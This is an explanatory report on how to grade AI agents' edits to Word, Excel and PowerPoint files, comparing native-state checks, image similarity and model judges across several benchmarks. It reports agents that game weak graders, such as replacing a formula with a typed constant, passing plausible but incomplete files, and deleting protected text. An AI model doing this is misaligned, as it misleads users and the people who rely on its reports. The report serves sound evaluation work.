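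Dropout may work less well for document rubrics. It helps when criteria are broad, such as "well organized", because a model can satisfy those with a template. In the strong OBM-032 rubric, each criterion covers a specific obligation, and an edit that replaces a formula with a typed number fails only one. If training dropped four of the eight criteria at random, that edit would tie with a perfect one half of the time. It would still score lower on average, but the agent would get a weaker and noisier signal to keep the formula. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, which would solve this problem, but they have not tested it.

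## How can a grader check the edit inside the file?

Most criteria in the strong rubric for OBM-032 have one exact answer, so a program can check them by opening the files and reading the objects inside. In the most direct comparison so far, native-state checks accepted 5.5 percent of bad Word edits, less than half the rate of a strong model judge with tools, but they also rejected one good edit in six.

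### The procedure

A native-state check of California's total in the review workbook takes five steps:

1. The grader loads the starting workbook and the submitted one, and works on copies so that it can't alter either.
2. It locates the target object, which here is the cell for California's total in January 2024.
3. It reads the property it needs, such as the cell's value or formula.
4. It compares that property with the expected value, 20,075,477.
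5. It compares the protected objects, such as the raw source records, with the same objects in the starting workbook.

It is safer for a grader to find a cell by its row and column labels than by a fixed address such as B14, which points to the wrong cell if the agent inserted a row above it for a good reason. In a slide deck, the grader can follow the links from the slide to its chart and from the chart to its embedded workbook, as Wu and Wu did when they inspected submissions.

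If an agent has rearranged a file, the grader may be unable to match the old objects with the new ones. When that happens, Wu and Wu's checker for simple slide edits marks every later check as failed. The agent Doubao passed only 1 of the checker's 20 tasks and scored exactly 10 out of 100 on the other 19, which is the score a deck gets for being readable. This suggests that the checker never matched the objects in those decks, in which case the edits could have been right or wrong. A grader should record "not found" separately from "wrong value", even if neither counts as a pass.

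The comparison with the expected value needs a tolerance that allows for rounding in the reference. Wu and Wu's checker rejected the exact figure because the reference was rounded to the nearest 100 MWh and the tolerance was well under 1 MWh. A tolerance of 50 MWh would have accepted the exact figure and still caught the original error of 630,000 MWh.

Comparing protected objects can also produce false fails. The operator of another agent, WorkBuddy, said five Word tasks failed because the agent had renumbered style identifiers, which readers never see. The stored records don't confirm this explanation. A grader can avoid the problem by looking up the style behind each identifier and comparing the styles' properties.

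### Three ways to read a file

Reading the raw XML is fast, works on any computer and gives access to everything in the file. But the grader has to work out things that Word would normally work out, such as whether a word is bold. A word can be bold because its own run is marked bold or because it inherits bold from a style. A check that looks only for the bold tag on the run will reject words that inherit bold from a style.

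The raw XML can also look right when the document is broken. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Word formatting and found that some unzipped the document, changed the XML and zipped it up again. Sometimes this left references that no longer matched, and Word then rejected the file or silently discarded the change. A grader that read only the edited XML would have passed the edit.

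A library such as python-docx or openpyxl turns the XML into easier-to-use objects, but it doesn't do everything the office program does. For a run with no bold setting of its own, python-docx returns an empty value instead of true or false, which means the run inherits the setting. A grader that treats the empty value as "not bold" makes the same mistake as the raw XML check.

Because openpyxl returns either formulas or stored values, the verifier described in *SkillFlow* (2026) loads each workbook twice and warns if a formula has no stored value. A worse problem is that openpyxl doesn't read everything in a workbook. According to openpyxl's *Tutorial*, shapes disappear from an existing file when a script opens it and saves it under the same name. An agent that edits with openpyxl may therefore delete a shape, and a preservation check written with openpyxl wouldn't detect the loss, because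 the library ignores shapes in both the original and the edited file.

The third option is to open the file in the office program and read the properties there. Ding and colleagues do this through COM, a Windows interface that lets a script control Word. Word works out inherited settings, so the script reads a word as bold whether the bold comes from its style or its own setting.

But the program's report can differ from the contents of the saved file. In some picture-editing tasks, Park and colleagues found that Word reported the requested effect even though the saved file lacked the image layer Word normally writes for that effect. So for some commands, their grader also checks the saved XML.

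### Checking a list and a chart

In a real Word list, the numbers are not part of the paragraphs' text. Word generates them and makes them available in a property called `ListString`. If an agent has typed "1." at the start of an ordinary paragraph, the numeral is in the text and `ListString` is empty. The check can be short:

```
for each paragraph p that should have the label n:
    require p.ListString == n               # "1.", "2.", "3."
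    require p.text == its text in the starting file
```

The second requirement catches an agent that applies a real list but also types the numerals. An agent could still pass by making three separate lists of one item each, starting at 1, 2 and 3. To catch this, the grader could copy the document, insert a new item after the first, and check that the old "2." becomes "3.".

For the chart in OBM-032, the grader has to read two copies of the same number:

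```
chart  = the native chart on the slide      # a pasted picture fails here
shown  = January's value for California in the chart's own XML
source = the cell in the embedded workbook that the chart refers to
require shown  is within tolerance of the approved figure
require source is within tolerance of the approved figure
```

The grader must compare both numbers with the approved figure, not just with each other, because they already agree in the unedited deck. It must also follow the chart's reference to find the source cell. Otherwise an agent could pass by typing the approved figure into an unused part of the embedded workbook.

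### The formula-response test

The final evaluation in *SheetAlign* would accept a typed number in place of a formula. Excel recalculates each workbook, and the comparison program then compares only the values of formula cells, rounded to two decimal places.

Testing whether the cell contains a formula is better, but `=15` is a formula too. The formula-response test changes an input, recalculates the workbook and checks whether the result moves by the right amount:

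```
copy = duplicate(submission)
recalculate(copy)
before = copy[target]
copy[input] = copy[input] + change
recalculate(copy)
after = copy[target]
require after - before == the expected effect of the change
```

Suppose cells A1 to A5 hold the numbers 1 to 5 and A6 should hold their total. The table shows what happens to six possible entries in A6 when the grader adds 10 to A5, and when it adds 10 to A1 instead.

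| Entry in A6 | Value at first | After adding 10 to A5 | After adding 10 to A1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(A1:A5)` | 15 | 25 | 25 | Pass |
| `=A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` | 15 | 25 | 25 | Pass |
| 15, typed | 15 | 15 | 15 | Fail |
| `=15` | 15 | 15 | 15 | Fail |
| `=SUM(A1:A4)+5` | 15 | 15 | 25 | Fail |
| `=A5*3` | 15 | 45 | 15 | Fail |

All six entries start with the right value. The test accepts both correct formulas even though they look different, whereas comparing formulas as text could wrongly fail one of them. The last two rows show why the grader should change more than one input and check how much the result changes. `=SUM(A1:A4)+5` updates correctly when A1 changes but doesn't update when A5 changes, and `=A5*3` changes by the wrong amount when A5 changes.

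Wu and Wu's benchmark includes a check of this kind, called `formula_reacts_to_source`, which helped to catch the constant in OBM-034.

An older benchmark, *SpreadsheetBench* (2024), also changed the data, but it did so to catch solutions that work for only one set of numbers. It applied each agent's solution to several workbooks with the same layout and different values, then compared the results with the correct answers. However, a script that calculates each total and enters it as a plain number could pass every case without adding any formulas to the workbook.

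The recalculation needs a real spreadsheet program. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a commercial agent whose server recalculates each workbook in LibreOffice, without opening a window, and then reads the values back. It also warns that different programs can give different results for the same formula. A grader is safest using the same program as the user.

Some correct formulas don't respond to every change. A bonus that applies only above 100 sales won't change if the grader raises sales from 50 to 60. A formula that uses today's date may give a different result the next day even if nobody edits the file. The task's designer has to choose inputs that should affect the result and work out how much it should change.

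The test also can't prove that a formula is right for every input. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) notes that trivial tests, such as setting all inputs to 0 or 1, catch some errors but can't verify accuracy. There are usually no correct answers to test a new spreadsheet model against. But an editing benchmark often has a correct reference workbook, so its grader can make the same change in that workbook and the agent's, then compare the results.

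Some typed numbers are acceptable. The definitions in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, allow an agent to type an assumption such as a growth rate if the agent marks it as an input, but not to type a number into a calculation cell. In an editing task, a grader can compare the edited file with the starting file, because a cell that held a formula before the edit should normally hold one afterwards.

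### WordEval

*WordEval* (Park and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of native-state checks in Word. Of its 642 cases, 546 ask for a single edit and together cover 231 Word commands, from bold text to chart labels. The other 96 combine several edits in one document.

Park and colleagues took the commands from Word's menus. They started with 5,638 entries, which reduced to 2,569 distinct commands. They excluded commands that don't change the document, such as zooming, and those whose effects a program can't verify. They also left out some kinds of work, such as mail merge and spell-checking. This left 992 commands, from which they chose 231 across 15 areas of Word.

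A program generates each case from a specification, which also supplies the agent's instruction and the list of properties to check. The program builds a small document in which the edit is possible, uses Word's automation to carry out the command, and saves the result as the reference file. For a command with many settings, it generates up to eight versions, so an agent can't do well by knowing only one setting.

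If the request is to make the word "Target" bold, the target check compares that word's bold property in the submission with the reference. For character formatting, the preservation checks can include the text and formatting of other words and the number of paragraphs. An agent passes only if every check passes, but the preservation checks cover only selected properties for each type of command, so they could miss damage elsewhere in the document.

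Park and colleagues tested eight agent systems, each a language model with software that lets it work on files. Three people also did all the tasks in Word. The table shows the percentage of cases each passed.

| System | Single edits | Combined edits | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 87.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 67.6 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
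| OpenCode (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| ZCode (GLM-5.2) | 58.2 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 54.9 | 40.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3.8-27B) | 50.4 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| Mini Agent (MiniMax M3) | 47.3 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Three people, on average | 85.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

Newer models are already available, so the table doesn't show what the best agents can do now. The three people scored 78.8, 81.3 and 88.3 percent, so their average isn't an upper limit. The best of them did slightly better than Opus 5.

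Some low scores reflect missing files more than incorrect edits. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 56.5 percent overall, but it handed in no document in 41.7 percent of cases. It had a limit of 50 steps and ten minutes per case, which may be part of the reason. About 97 percent of the documents it did hand in passed, compared with about 90 percent for Opus 5, though the cases it finished may have been easier.

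Park and colleagues examined all 59 wrong documents that Opus 5 handed in and found that the requested object was usually there. In 39 percent, the object had a wrong setting, such as footnotes numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of a, b, c. In another 34 percent, the document's structure differed from the reference. Only 12 percent lacked a required element. A grader that tested only whether the new object existed would have missed most of these errors.

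Pictures were the hardest area, with an average pass rate of 44.9 percent across the eight systems, and tables were the easiest, at 83.2 percent. Combining edits caused further failures, especially when the edits affected the layout. In eight of the layout cases, GLM-5.2 could make every required edit separately, but it passed only two of those cases when it had to make the edits together.

### Comparing graders with people

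To test the grader, Park and colleagues collected 303 documents that agents had produced. Three people judged each one by comparing it with the starting document in Word, without seeing any automatic verdict. They were instructed to accept any valid way of carrying out the request. Park and colleagues then removed 41 documents that wouldn't open or had structural errors and four on which the judges reached no clear majority. A majority of the judges passed 167 of the remaining 258 documents and failed the other 91.

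The table compares the paper's native-state grader with other methods. The false-pass rate is the share of the 91 bad documents that a method accepted, and the false-fail rate is the share of the 167 good documents that it rejected.

| Grader | False passes | False-pass rate | False fails | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-state checks | 5 | 5.5% | 28 | 16.8% |
| Image similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 | 45.1% | 27 | 16.2% |
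| Image similarity of at least 0.999 | 7 | 7.7% | 46 | 27.5% |
| Word's revision comparison | 2 | 2.2% | 100 | 59.9% |
| Model judge with tools | 11 | 12.1% | 20 | 12.0% |

The native-state checks rarely accept a bad edit because they test the specific properties the edit should change. When they fail good edits, it is probably mostly because they compare each submission with a single reference. In one equation task, for instance, Opus 5 inserted an invisible character that didn't change how the equation looked but kept the document from matching the reference.

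Image similarity accepts so many bad edits because most of the page stays the same. The measure, SSIM, compares small patches of two page images and averages the results, with 1 meaning identical. If a missing edit affects 0.5 percent of the page and the similarity there drops to zero, the average is still 0.995. Raising the threshold to 0.999 catches most of these cases but rejects more good documents, probably because a small shift in the text can then make a good document fail.

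One document with the wrong header style passed even at 0.999, although both the people and the native-state checks rejected it. Many visible differences are also easy to miss. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a checklist of 81 properties and page images from before and after a formatting change. It found only 35 percent of the changed properties and often missed changes to fonts and line spacing.

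Word's revision comparison, which lists the differences between two documents, has the opposite problem. It has the lowest false-pass rate in the table, but only because it rejects almost everything that differs from the reference. It reported every SmartArt diagram as one deleted shape and one inserted shape, whether or not the agent had edited it correctly, so it rejected all 13 correct ones. A grader that rejected every document would have a false-pass rate of zero, so this rate means little without the false-fail rate.

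The model judge was GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than the GPT-5.6 that Park and colleagues tested as an agent. It could inspect the starting document and the submission with software tools but did not have the reference, which probably explains why it accepted both more legitimate alternatives and more bad edits than the native-state checks did. It made 31 mistakes in total, and the native-state checks made 33. Its false-pass rate was twice as high, but the difference was six documents, so another sample could give a different ratio.

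Better instructions might narrow the gap. The instructions in *DUET* (2026) require a model grading Excel work to determine what a correct result must contain before it looks at the output, then compare the output with the starting workbook cell by cell and read the formulas as well as their values. A designer could also use both methods and send documents to a person when the results differ.

For training, the false-pass rate matters more than the table suggests, because agents fail often on hard tasks. If only 100 of an agent's 1,000 attempts are good, native-state checks would accept about 83 good files and 50 bad ones at the rates in the table, so 37 percent of the rewarded files would be bad. That share would be 55 percent with the model judge and 83 percent with image similarity at 0.99. The rates in the table could also change during training.

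### What native-state checks cost

The most serious problem is that these checks can reject good work. Wu and Wu describe a task in which an agent's speaker notes gave the right numbers and stated that four cancelled flights were excluded. The checker rejected the notes because they lacked a particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded". Native-state checks work well for settings and numbers, but checks on a document's wording can be as fragile as a keyword search.

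A single reference is even less suitable when experts disagree. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, graded professional analysts' financial models of the same company against one another, and the median score was 0.33 out of 1. Code can still check that past figures match the source and that forecasts contain live formulas, but it shouldn't require the forecasts to match one analyst's.

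The checks also tie the grader to particular software. Park and colleagues' grader and the one in *WordInferBench* both need Windows and Microsoft Word. Running these programs is manageable for a benchmark with a few hundred cases, but reinforcement learning may produce many thousands of files. *SheetAlign* uses Excel only for the final evaluation, not during training. A grader could also run XML and library checks alongside the surface checks as a first filter, then open only the files that pass in the office program.

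Another limitation of *WordEval* is that its documents contain little beyond what each edit needs, so an agent has less to damage or confuse with the target than it would in a real report. Ding and colleagues instead used 272 real documents from the web. They chose an object whose formatting matched another object in the same document, reset its formatting to the defaults and asked the agent to restore it. The original document served as the reference. *Back to the Future* (2026) applies a similar idea to spreadsheets by removing objects such as charts and formulas from real workbooks and generating instructions to put them back. Both methods provide realistic files with known answers, but the requests are still artificial.

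Writing the checks takes work too. In Wu and Wu's benchmark, the medium tasks average about seven checks each, and the hard ones have between 34 and 63. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, built graders for 100 longer office tasks that took people an average of 2.3 hours each. Experts revised a detailed rubric for every task, and the team turned it into code and then resolved the cases where the code and human graders disagreed. *WordEval* avoids much of this labour because one specification produces both the task and its checks, although people still reviewed every case. Single commands such as "make this word bold" therefore take much less work to grade than the requests people usually send to an assistant.

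## Does a delivered file mean a finished edit?

A delivered file is reasonable evidence of a finished edit only when the request is short and simple. In a test from September 2026, three AI products delivered complete sets of office files for at least 92 percent of the hardest tasks, but none of those sets met every requirement. The best product met every requirement on 86 percent of the easiest tasks. A grader that checked only whether the files existed and opened would have passed nearly everything in both groups.

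### The contract in OfficeEditBench

The test used OfficeEditBench, Wu and Wu's benchmark of 170 tasks, which includes the California electricity task, OBM-032. Each of the 50 easy tasks requires a small change to one file, such as to a date, a formula or a table heading. The 70 medium tasks are business edits that can affect other parts of a document or a linked file. Each of the 50 hard tasks involves a workbook of at least 160,000 rows, a deck of at least 112 slides and a Word document of at least 86 pages, plus two or three files of evidence. Some of these hard tasks include a partial approval or a late amendment, and in eight the agent must ask a question before it starts.

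Every task has a contract with two conditions for the files:

```
for every target check t:      t(submission) passes
for every protected item q:    q(submission) matches q(starting files)
```

Each task has its own rule for what counts as a match. A submission earns a strict pass only if it passes every check. Wu and Wu also give each submission a partial score out of 100. The table shows each product's strict pass rate, with its average partial score in brackets.

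| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 86% (91.6) | 58% (63.6) | 84% (98.4) |
| Medium (70) | 53% (82.4) | 50% (78.4) | 63% (89.0) |
| Hard (50) | 0% (45.9) | 0% (43.5) | 0% (51.3) |

On the hard tasks, WorkBuddy delivered 46 complete sets of readable files, Doubao 50 and Codex 49. The partial scores show that many failed submissions contained a lot of correct work. For example, Codex's 26 failed submissions on the medium tasks averaged 70 out of 100.

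All three products passed OBM-032 with full marks. Agents can therefore carry one correction through a workbook, a chart and the written conclusions without changing anything else, at least when the task specifies the figure and where it belongs. A hard task specifies 14 to 43 operations in much larger files.

### Too little and too much

WorkBuddy's results on the medium tasks are detailed enough to separate under-editing from over-editing, and both were common. Wu and Wu recorded 33 failures. In 11 of them, the agent preserved everything it should have but failed at least one target check. In 8, it passed every target check but changed something protected. The other 14 had both problems. A grader without preservation checks would have passed the 8 over-edited submissions.

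In task OBM-058, the agent had to change the definition of a delayed flight to one that is at least 15 minutes late. WorkBuddy under-edited the document. It wrote the new rule correctly but left a paragraph and a table that still described a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time. A check that only searched for the new threshold would have passed the edit. None of the three products passed this task.

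None of them passed OBM-062 either, the task with the new payment deadline. WorkBuddy dropped the invoice condition from both the text and a table, which is over-editing by deletion. A reader could easily miss this because the new sentence makes sense without the condition, and would have to compare it with the old sentence to see that the buyer had lost a protection.

In its submission for OBM-034, WorkBuddy reportedly replaced the AVERAGE formula with a constant. The submission scored 76.9, so a grader with a pass mark of 75 would have accepted it. Codex got full marks on the same task, so the requirement to keep a working formula was achievable.

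Codex passed the target checks in all 50 easy tasks, and its only failures were the eight workbooks with the unhidden sheet. Because the same change happened eight times, the way Codex saved those workbooks probably caused it, though Wu and Wu didn't trace the cause. They don't consider the workbooks unusable, and a user could hide the sheet again in seconds. But a user who didn't notice might send a client a sheet the client wasn't supposed to see. Strict grading counts an unhidden sheet and a wrong total equally as failures, so the pass rate doesn't show how serious the failures were.

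### Is zero a fair result for the hard tasks?

The zero could mean that agents rarely finish long office edits, or that the checker demands more than a user would.

The target checks support the first explanation. No hard submission passed all of its target checks, so none would have passed even if Wu and Wu had ignored preservation. Most fell well short. On average, Codex earned 44 percent of the available target score, WorkBuddy 41 percent on the files it delivered, and Doubao 35 percent. The best hard submission, from WorkBuddy, scored 90 out of 100. It put an approved figure for France into the workbook and the chart, but failed a check on a review note and others on content outside the request.

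There is also a good case that the rule is too strict. Each hard task has between 34 and 63 checks. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass all 34 checks 2.8 percent of the time and all 63 checks 0.1 percent of the time. It could easily get no strict passes in 50 tasks while meeting nine-tenths of the requirements.

One of the preservation checks also looks suspicious. It checks the Word document's text outside the requested changes, and it failed for all 49 sets of files that Codex delivered, 45 of Doubao's 50 and 34 of WorkBuddy's 46. The products may have rewritten text they weren't asked to change, or the check may count changes that a user would accept. The failure counts don't show which is true, because a document counts as one failure whether it has one altered sentence or fifty.

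Some target checks may also be unfair. In a medium task, the checker rejected speaker notes because they lacked a particular phrase, and at least two of WorkBuddy's hard submissions failed checks on notes that did contain text. If many note checks depend on exact wording, they would lower the target scores.

Unfinished work probably explains most of the zero pass rate on hard tasks. A few fussy checks could fail a nearly perfect submission, but they are unlikely to reduce a finished one to 44 percent of the target score. The checker passes its own reference answer for every hard task, so a strict pass is possible, though the references and the checker may rest on the same assumptions. The share of hard submissions that a user would accept is probably low but above zero. Nobody has asked independent reviewers to judge them, so there is no better estimate.

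Checker errors matter more when comparing the products. In OBM-037, Codex failed only because its exact figure differed from the rounded reference. Correcting that verdict would raise its total on medium tasks from 44 passes to 45. Doubao may have lost far more passes, because 19 of its 21 failures on easy tasks were slide decks in which the checker probably never matched the old objects with the new ones. On the 30 other easy tasks, Doubao passed 28, WorkBuddy 24 and Codex 22, so excluding slides moves Doubao from last place to first.

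The products also didn't get the same number of attempts. WorkBuddy needed three tries to deliver one easy task, and Doubao's hard results come from a final version after reruns and corrections. The records for Codex's easy and hard tasks don't show how the graded attempts were chosen. Wu and Wu can't rule out that an agent had access to the reference answers. Their results are useful for learning how edits fail, but don't show which product is best.

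### Agents that accept their own plausible output

*DocOps*, released in July 2026, reported more success under a strict grader, but on smaller files. The benchmark has 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF. Fifty ask for a single edit, 40 combine several edits, 60 require a long series of changes to one document, and 60 draw on several documents. The grader reads the native state of the files, looks for key phrases and checks that specified content outside the request is intact.

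The best configuration, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written instructions for handling each type of file, passed 67.1 percent of the tasks, though newer models are already available. The software around the model made a large difference. The same model passed only 13.8 percent when it had to use a fixed set of document tools and could take only a few steps.

Pass rates fell sharply on long tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 percent of the single edits but only 23.7 percent of the tasks with several documents. Both figures are averages that include the restricted tools, so the model probably did better in Codex. Excel had the steepest fall. Across all systems tested, the average pass rate for workbooks fell from 43.3 percent on combined edits to 5.8 percent on long workflows, while the rate for PDFs fell from 38.6 to 23.3 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the parts of a file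 depend on one another. An error in one cell can spread through every formula that refers to it, while changing one page of a PDF usually doesn't affect the others.

The researchers sorted the failures into three types:

- **Losing track of the document.** The agent makes each local edit but loses the overall state. In one example, it edited pages of a PDF and left outdated or misplaced pages in the final file.
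- **Accepting a plausible result.** The agent produces a file that looks right but breaks a requirement of the task. One workbook had believable numbers in its key cells, but the required formulas were missing or wrong.
- **Destructive editing.** The agent makes the visible change by damaging the document's structure. In one deck, a table looked corrected on the slide, but the native table underneath didn't contain the right update.

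Together these types account for most of the failed runs, and the most common was accepting a plausible result. Agents often read their files back before finishing, but only in a general way that, like a surface check, missed the particular formula or heading level the task required. Telling an agent to "check your work" may therefore achieve little if the agent only confirms that the file opens and the cells contain numbers.

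The researchers assigned these types largely by which checks failed, so the types describe the faults in the file better than they describe what the agent did. A workbook with a missing formula counts as a verification failure even if the agent looked at the cell and wrongly decided that a number would do. A destroyed formula could also fit the third type. The finding that plausible results were the most common failure is therefore good evidence about the files but weaker evidence that agents skipped a check.

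More specific checking seems to help. *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes PPTPilot, a slide-editing agent in which a second model compares the edited deck with the instructions and sends back a list of faults. With up to three rounds of corrections, the agent's average score rose from 2.36 to 2.84 out of 5 for following instructions and from 2.69 to 3.21 for visual quality. Most of the corrections came by the second round, and the average deck was still well short of full marks.

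### What other benchmarks find

Three other benchmarks separate partial success from a finished job. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) contains 321 business tasks in workbooks that average almost 12 sheets. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 PowerPoint tasks. Zhou and colleagues graded 100 longer office jobs, first testing whether each file was usable, then giving points for completed work and deducting them for damage. The table shows the best agent's results on each benchmark. The scales and tasks differ too much to compare rows directly.

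| Benchmark | Material | Best partial result | Best strict pass rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wu, hard tasks | All three formats together | 51.3 of 100 | 0% | Not tested |
| *DocOps* | Office files and PDFs | Not reported | 67.1% | Not tested |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Workbooks | 77.2% of target cells | 34.9% | Not tested |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Slides | 0.81 of 1 | 62% | 0.90 of 1, 80% strict |
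| Ofengenden and colleagues | Slides | 2.57 of 5 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Office files and PDFs | 17.9 of 100 | Not reported | 27.8 of 100 |

An unfinished spreadsheet can pass for a finished one. In the financial modelling tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 got an average of 89.7 percent of the target cells right but completed only 34 percent of the tasks. A task counts as completed only if every target cell is right, so the failed workbooks had about 84 percent right on average. These tasks require changes to more than 1,100 cells on average, so a typical failed workbook could contain more than 900 correct changes. A person who spot-checked five of the changed cells would have a good chance of finding no error.

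Finding the faults in an existing workbook was harder. In those tasks, Opus 4.6 got 50.4 percent of the target cells right and completed 12 percent of the tasks. Across the benchmark, it failed most often because it looked at too little of the workbook or chose the wrong cells to change. In one banking model, it filled the gaps with formulas from general financial knowledge, such as total equity divided by the number of shares. The formulas were correct in principle but referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1 percent of the target cells were right.

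The partial score, which is the share of target cells that are correct, can also hide differences between agents. The researchers ran the same model, GLM-5, in four different agent programs on 50 tasks. The programs' average partial scores were within about four points of each other, but the best program completed 15.5 percent of the tasks, while the two worst each completed 8.7 percent.

In the slide benchmarks, agents often do only part of the job. In tests by Gandhi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62 percent of the tasks when it edited the files with code, and its unfinished decks scored about 0.5 out of 1 on average. When it used a mouse and keyboard instead, it completed 45 percent, and its unfinished decks averaged about 0.2. The unfinished decks it edited with code were therefore closer to complete, and probably harder to recognize as unfinished.

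Ofengenden and colleagues found that PPTPilot scored lower when the judges were given a list of the structural differences between the decks. Its score from one judge for following instructions fell from 3.76 to 2.36, and its score from another for visual quality fell from 4.54 to 2.40. The researchers conclude that the higher scores are inflated, but their own human ratings make this less certain. Twenty-five experts gave PPTPilot 3.86 and 3.81 on a sample of about a tenth of the benchmark. The sample may have been easier than the whole, and people looking at slides can miss structural damage, but the judges with the list may also be harsher than the people who would use the decks.

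The benchmarks disagree most about how well people do. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, people fully completed 80 percent of the slide tasks. Zhou and colleagues took the best of at least two people's submissions for each job, but these averaged 27.8 out of 100 and scored zero on 29 percent of the jobs. The models scored zero on 38 to 51 percent. A submission scored zero if the file failed a usability check or if deductions cancelled all the credit. Some poor results are unsurprising, because the jobs were long and the people were junior workers. But the best human attempt scored zero so often that a low score for an agent is weak evidence that its work is worse than what an office would normally accept.

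Zhou and colleagues also found that whether an agent did better with code or with the screen depended on the benchmark. On their jobs, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 scored 14.4 when it edited files with code and 0.8 when it used only the screen. On OSWorld's office tasks, the order was reversed, with 55.6 for code and 68.9 for the screen. OSWorld's tasks are much shorter and its graders are different, so either difference could have caused the reversal. Still, good results on short office tasks may not carry over to long ones.

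Delivery may also become a less useful signal as agents improve. In Park and colleagues' tests of Word editing, about 96 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures had no document at all. Missing or invalid documents accounted for about 55 percent of failures for GPT-5.6, which passed more cases, and 29 percent for Opus 5, which passed the most. The rest of Opus 5's failures were valid Word files with the wrong edit, so a check for a valid file would miss most of its failures, though it would catch nearly all of Gemini's. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini's limits on time and steps may explain some of its missing files.

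## What can be checked when there is no single correct document?

When a request allows many good results, a grader can still recompute figures, trace statements to their sources, and look for missing parts or damaged text. It can also read the record of what the agent did. These checks can catch errors, but a document that passes them all may still be poor.

OBM-032 has one correct total and known places where it belongs. Requests such as "tidy this report" and "write the weekly summary" have no single correct result. Two careful editors would tidy the same report differently, and a grader that used one version as the reference would reject the other.

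### Checks that need no reference document

Suppose a manager asks an agent to write this week's summary from a workbook of jobs and add it to a running report. The workbook lists 46 jobs: 36 finished, 7 cancelled and 3 still open. The table shows what a grader could check without a model answer.

| What the grader checks | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Figures, by recalculating them from the source rows | A completion rate that doesn't match the rows | A correct figure that nobody needed |
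| Statements, by finding the source behind each one | A delay blamed on a supplier that no source mentions | A true statement that gives the wrong impression |
| Required parts | No list of open jobs | A list under the right heading that is hard to follow |
| Protected text, by comparing it with the starting file | A changed figure in last week's summary | A poor choice of what to add this week |
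| The record of actions | A copy emailed to a client without permission | Careless reading of a file the agent did open |

Even the figures can depend on a definition. The completion rate is 36/46, or 78 percent, with all jobs included, but 36/39, or 92 percent, without the cancelled ones. The designer has to settle the definition before grading begins. If neither the request nor the team's usual practice makes it clear, a fair grader would accept either figure as long as the summary includes the definition used.

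Tracing statements also takes some judgement. A program can confirm that a cited row exists, but a person or a language model usually has to decide whether the row supports the sentence.

When an agent is asked to tidy a report, a program can compare the names, dates, amounts and quotations in the two versions, ignoring their order. This would catch a lost figure even if the agent had moved the surrounding text. It would miss a change from "sales rose from 40 to 50" to "sales rose from 50 to 40", because both sentences contain the same numbers. The grader can also test structure, such as whether formulas, validation rules, native tables and bookmarks still work. *DocOps* lists these among the things that destructive edits break, and a tidy-up should normally leave them all working.

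### Reward Engine

Writing checks by hand for every open-ended request would take a lot of work. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, describe a system from Huawei in which language models write the checks from the task itself. Their running example is a weekly report with a completion rate of 92 percent, although the source rows give 78 percent. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can also pass a model judge that assesses it as a whole. The system works as follows:

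1. Three language models, called the Jury, list what a good result must achieve. They start from the task alone, then revise their lists after seeing three attempts by the agent. Another model merges the lists. For the weekly report, the Jury settles the reporting period and the definition of the completion rate.
2. The system marks each criterion as a testcase or a rubric. A testcase covers something that must be correct and gives a pass or a fail. A rubric covers quality and gives a fail, partial credit or full credit.
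3. A component called the Builder attaches each criterion to a check that the system can store and run again. The check may be code, such as a program that recalculates the rate from the source rows, or a model's judgement of evidence that it has first located.
4. The system tests the checks on sample outputs and repairs those that give wrong verdicts.
5. It freezes the finished set, called a RewardPack. The agent then does the task with the RewardPack available and can revise its work up to twice in response to failed checks.
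6. The Jury ranks this revised version against two others, one of which the agent made from the task alone. The system delivers the task-only version unless another ranks higher and fails no test that the task-only version passes.

Each check returns a verdict with a receipt that identifies the evidence, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The agent can use it to fix the figure, and a person can use it to confirm the verdict. Receipts also distinguish a wrong figure from missing evidence and from a check that crashed. A grader that gave zero in all three cases would sometimes penalise the agent for the grader's own faults.

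The checks stay frozen while the agent revises. Otherwise, a higher score could mean only that the checks had become easier. The system saves any changes to the checks for the next round. Frozen checks can still be wrong, and a loophole in one stays open for the whole round. If the Jury overlooks a requirement entirely, its review also cannot detect the omission.

Feng and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. They used 50 office tasks from Tencent's WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents. The scores below come from the benchmarks' own graders, and Reward Engine built and used its checks without access to them.

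| Result | Office tasks | Claw-Eval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of outputs that the RewardPack did not rank in the opposite order to the benchmark's grader | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs, agent alone | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs, version chosen by the system | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs, revised version every time | 56.0% | 87.5% |
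| Average score, agent alone | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Average score, version chosen by the system | 82.2 | 91.5 |

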